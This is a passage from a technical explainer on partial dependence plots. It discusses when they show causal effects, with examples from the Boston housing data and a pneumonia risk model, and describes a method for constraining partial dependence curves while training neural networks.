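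|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 140 |
| 2 | 135 | 135 |
| 4 | 134 | 130 |

The partial dependence curve falls by 0.5 per hour of exercise, which is the direct effect with weight held fixed. The total effect is a fall of 2.5 per hour. The standard-deviation index is 1 for the partial dependence curve and 5 for the total-effect curve. If exercise worked only through weight, its partial dependence index would be zero.

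The model is correct, but its inputs include weight, which is a consequence of exercise. To estimate the total effect of exercise, the analyst can refit the model without weight. Without a lottery, age would have to stay in the model because it is a confounder. Estimating even the direct effect would then require including any common causes of weight and blood pressure, such as diet.

Zhao and Hastie found direct and total effects in opposite directions in the Boston house price data. Prices tend to be higher further from the main employment centres, possibly because areas near the centres have more crime. In a random forest that also used crime and other local conditions as inputs, the ICE curves fell with distance, with most of the fall close to the centres. Buyers may therefore pay more to live near work if two districts are otherwise the same.

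Zhao and Hastie also looked at air pollution in the same data. The curves were fairly flat up to a high level of nitrogen oxides and then dropped. This would be a causal effect if pollution didn't influence any of the other inputs and those inputs blocked all confounding. Zhao and Hastie consider the first condition quite reasonable but leave open whether the drop comes from remaining confounding. For fuel economy in cars, three kinds of model disagreed on whether the small effect of acceleration was positive or negative, so a causal diagram alone would not have settled the question.

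### Setting a value "for everyone"

Current guidance for clinical research describes the plot in language that suggests an intervention. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer from August 2026, calls it the model's average prediction if an input "was set to a specific value for everyone". That describes the calculation accurately, but in the lottery example, setting exercise to 4 hours for everyone in the table gives 134, while getting everyone to exercise for 4 hours gives 130.

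The primer advises against using the plot for causal questions because it shows association, not cause and effect. That association is adjusted for the other inputs, which is why the plot can be interpreted causally under Zhao and Hastie's conditions. The primer's heart disease plots also don't support claims about patients in general, because the model had no separate test data, and the primer advises against drawing clinical conclusions from them.

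Confusing a prediction with the result of an intervention can be dangerous. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. A doctor who sent them home because of the low prediction would deprive them of the care that had kept their risk low.

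### Imposing a curve during training

Researchers sometimes know from theory or experiments what a curve should look like. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, published in July 2026, build this knowledge into the training of a neural network. Training minimises a loss, and theirs has two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) × mean of (prediction − outcome)² + λ × mean of [PD(x_S) − target(x_S)]².

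The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the target curve counts compared with the data. The researcher can specify the target curve exactly or give only its general form. If the researcher gives only the form, the program alternates between training the network and adjusting the curve's unknown constants, written a, b and c below.

| Problem | Constrained input | Form of the target |
|---|---|---|
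| Friedman's formula | x₁ and x₂ together | a × sin(b × x₁ × x₂) + c |
| A product of functions of two correlated inputs | x₁ | a × x₁³ × cos(b × x₁) + c |
| Strength of concrete | Age | a × ln(age) + b |
| Acidity (pH) of inland waters | Alkalinity | a × ln(alkalinity) + b |
| Swinging pendulum with friction | Angle | a × sin(angle) + b |

The constraint helped most when data were scarce. On the product problem, networks trained on 50 cases with the constraint applied at evenly spaced values predicted better than unconstrained networks trained on 300. On the concrete data, the advantage had disappeared by 100 training cases. Constraining x₄ and x₅ in Friedman's formula made little difference, because the network learned their linear effects without it.

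The points at which the program compared the curve with its target also mattered. In one test, Claes and colleagues trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. Comparing the curves only at ages in the training data did not reliably help, but comparing them at evenly spaced ages over the whole range brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. Targets that were somewhat wrong still helped outside the training range, as long as they had roughly the right shape. The method takes longer than ordinary training because every comparison requires averaging many predictions.

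The constraint applies only to the average, so individual ICE curves can still have implausible shapes. An imposed curve is also not evidence for the theory behind it. For example, a logarithmic curve for age shows only that the training worked, and concrete may not harden in this way.

A target taken from an experiment has to represent the same effect as the curve. In the lottery example, a trial would correctly measure a fall in blood pressure of 2.5 per hour of exercise. If a researcher imposed this slope on a model that also includes weight, the model could count the benefit of weight loss twice, once through exercise and once through weight.
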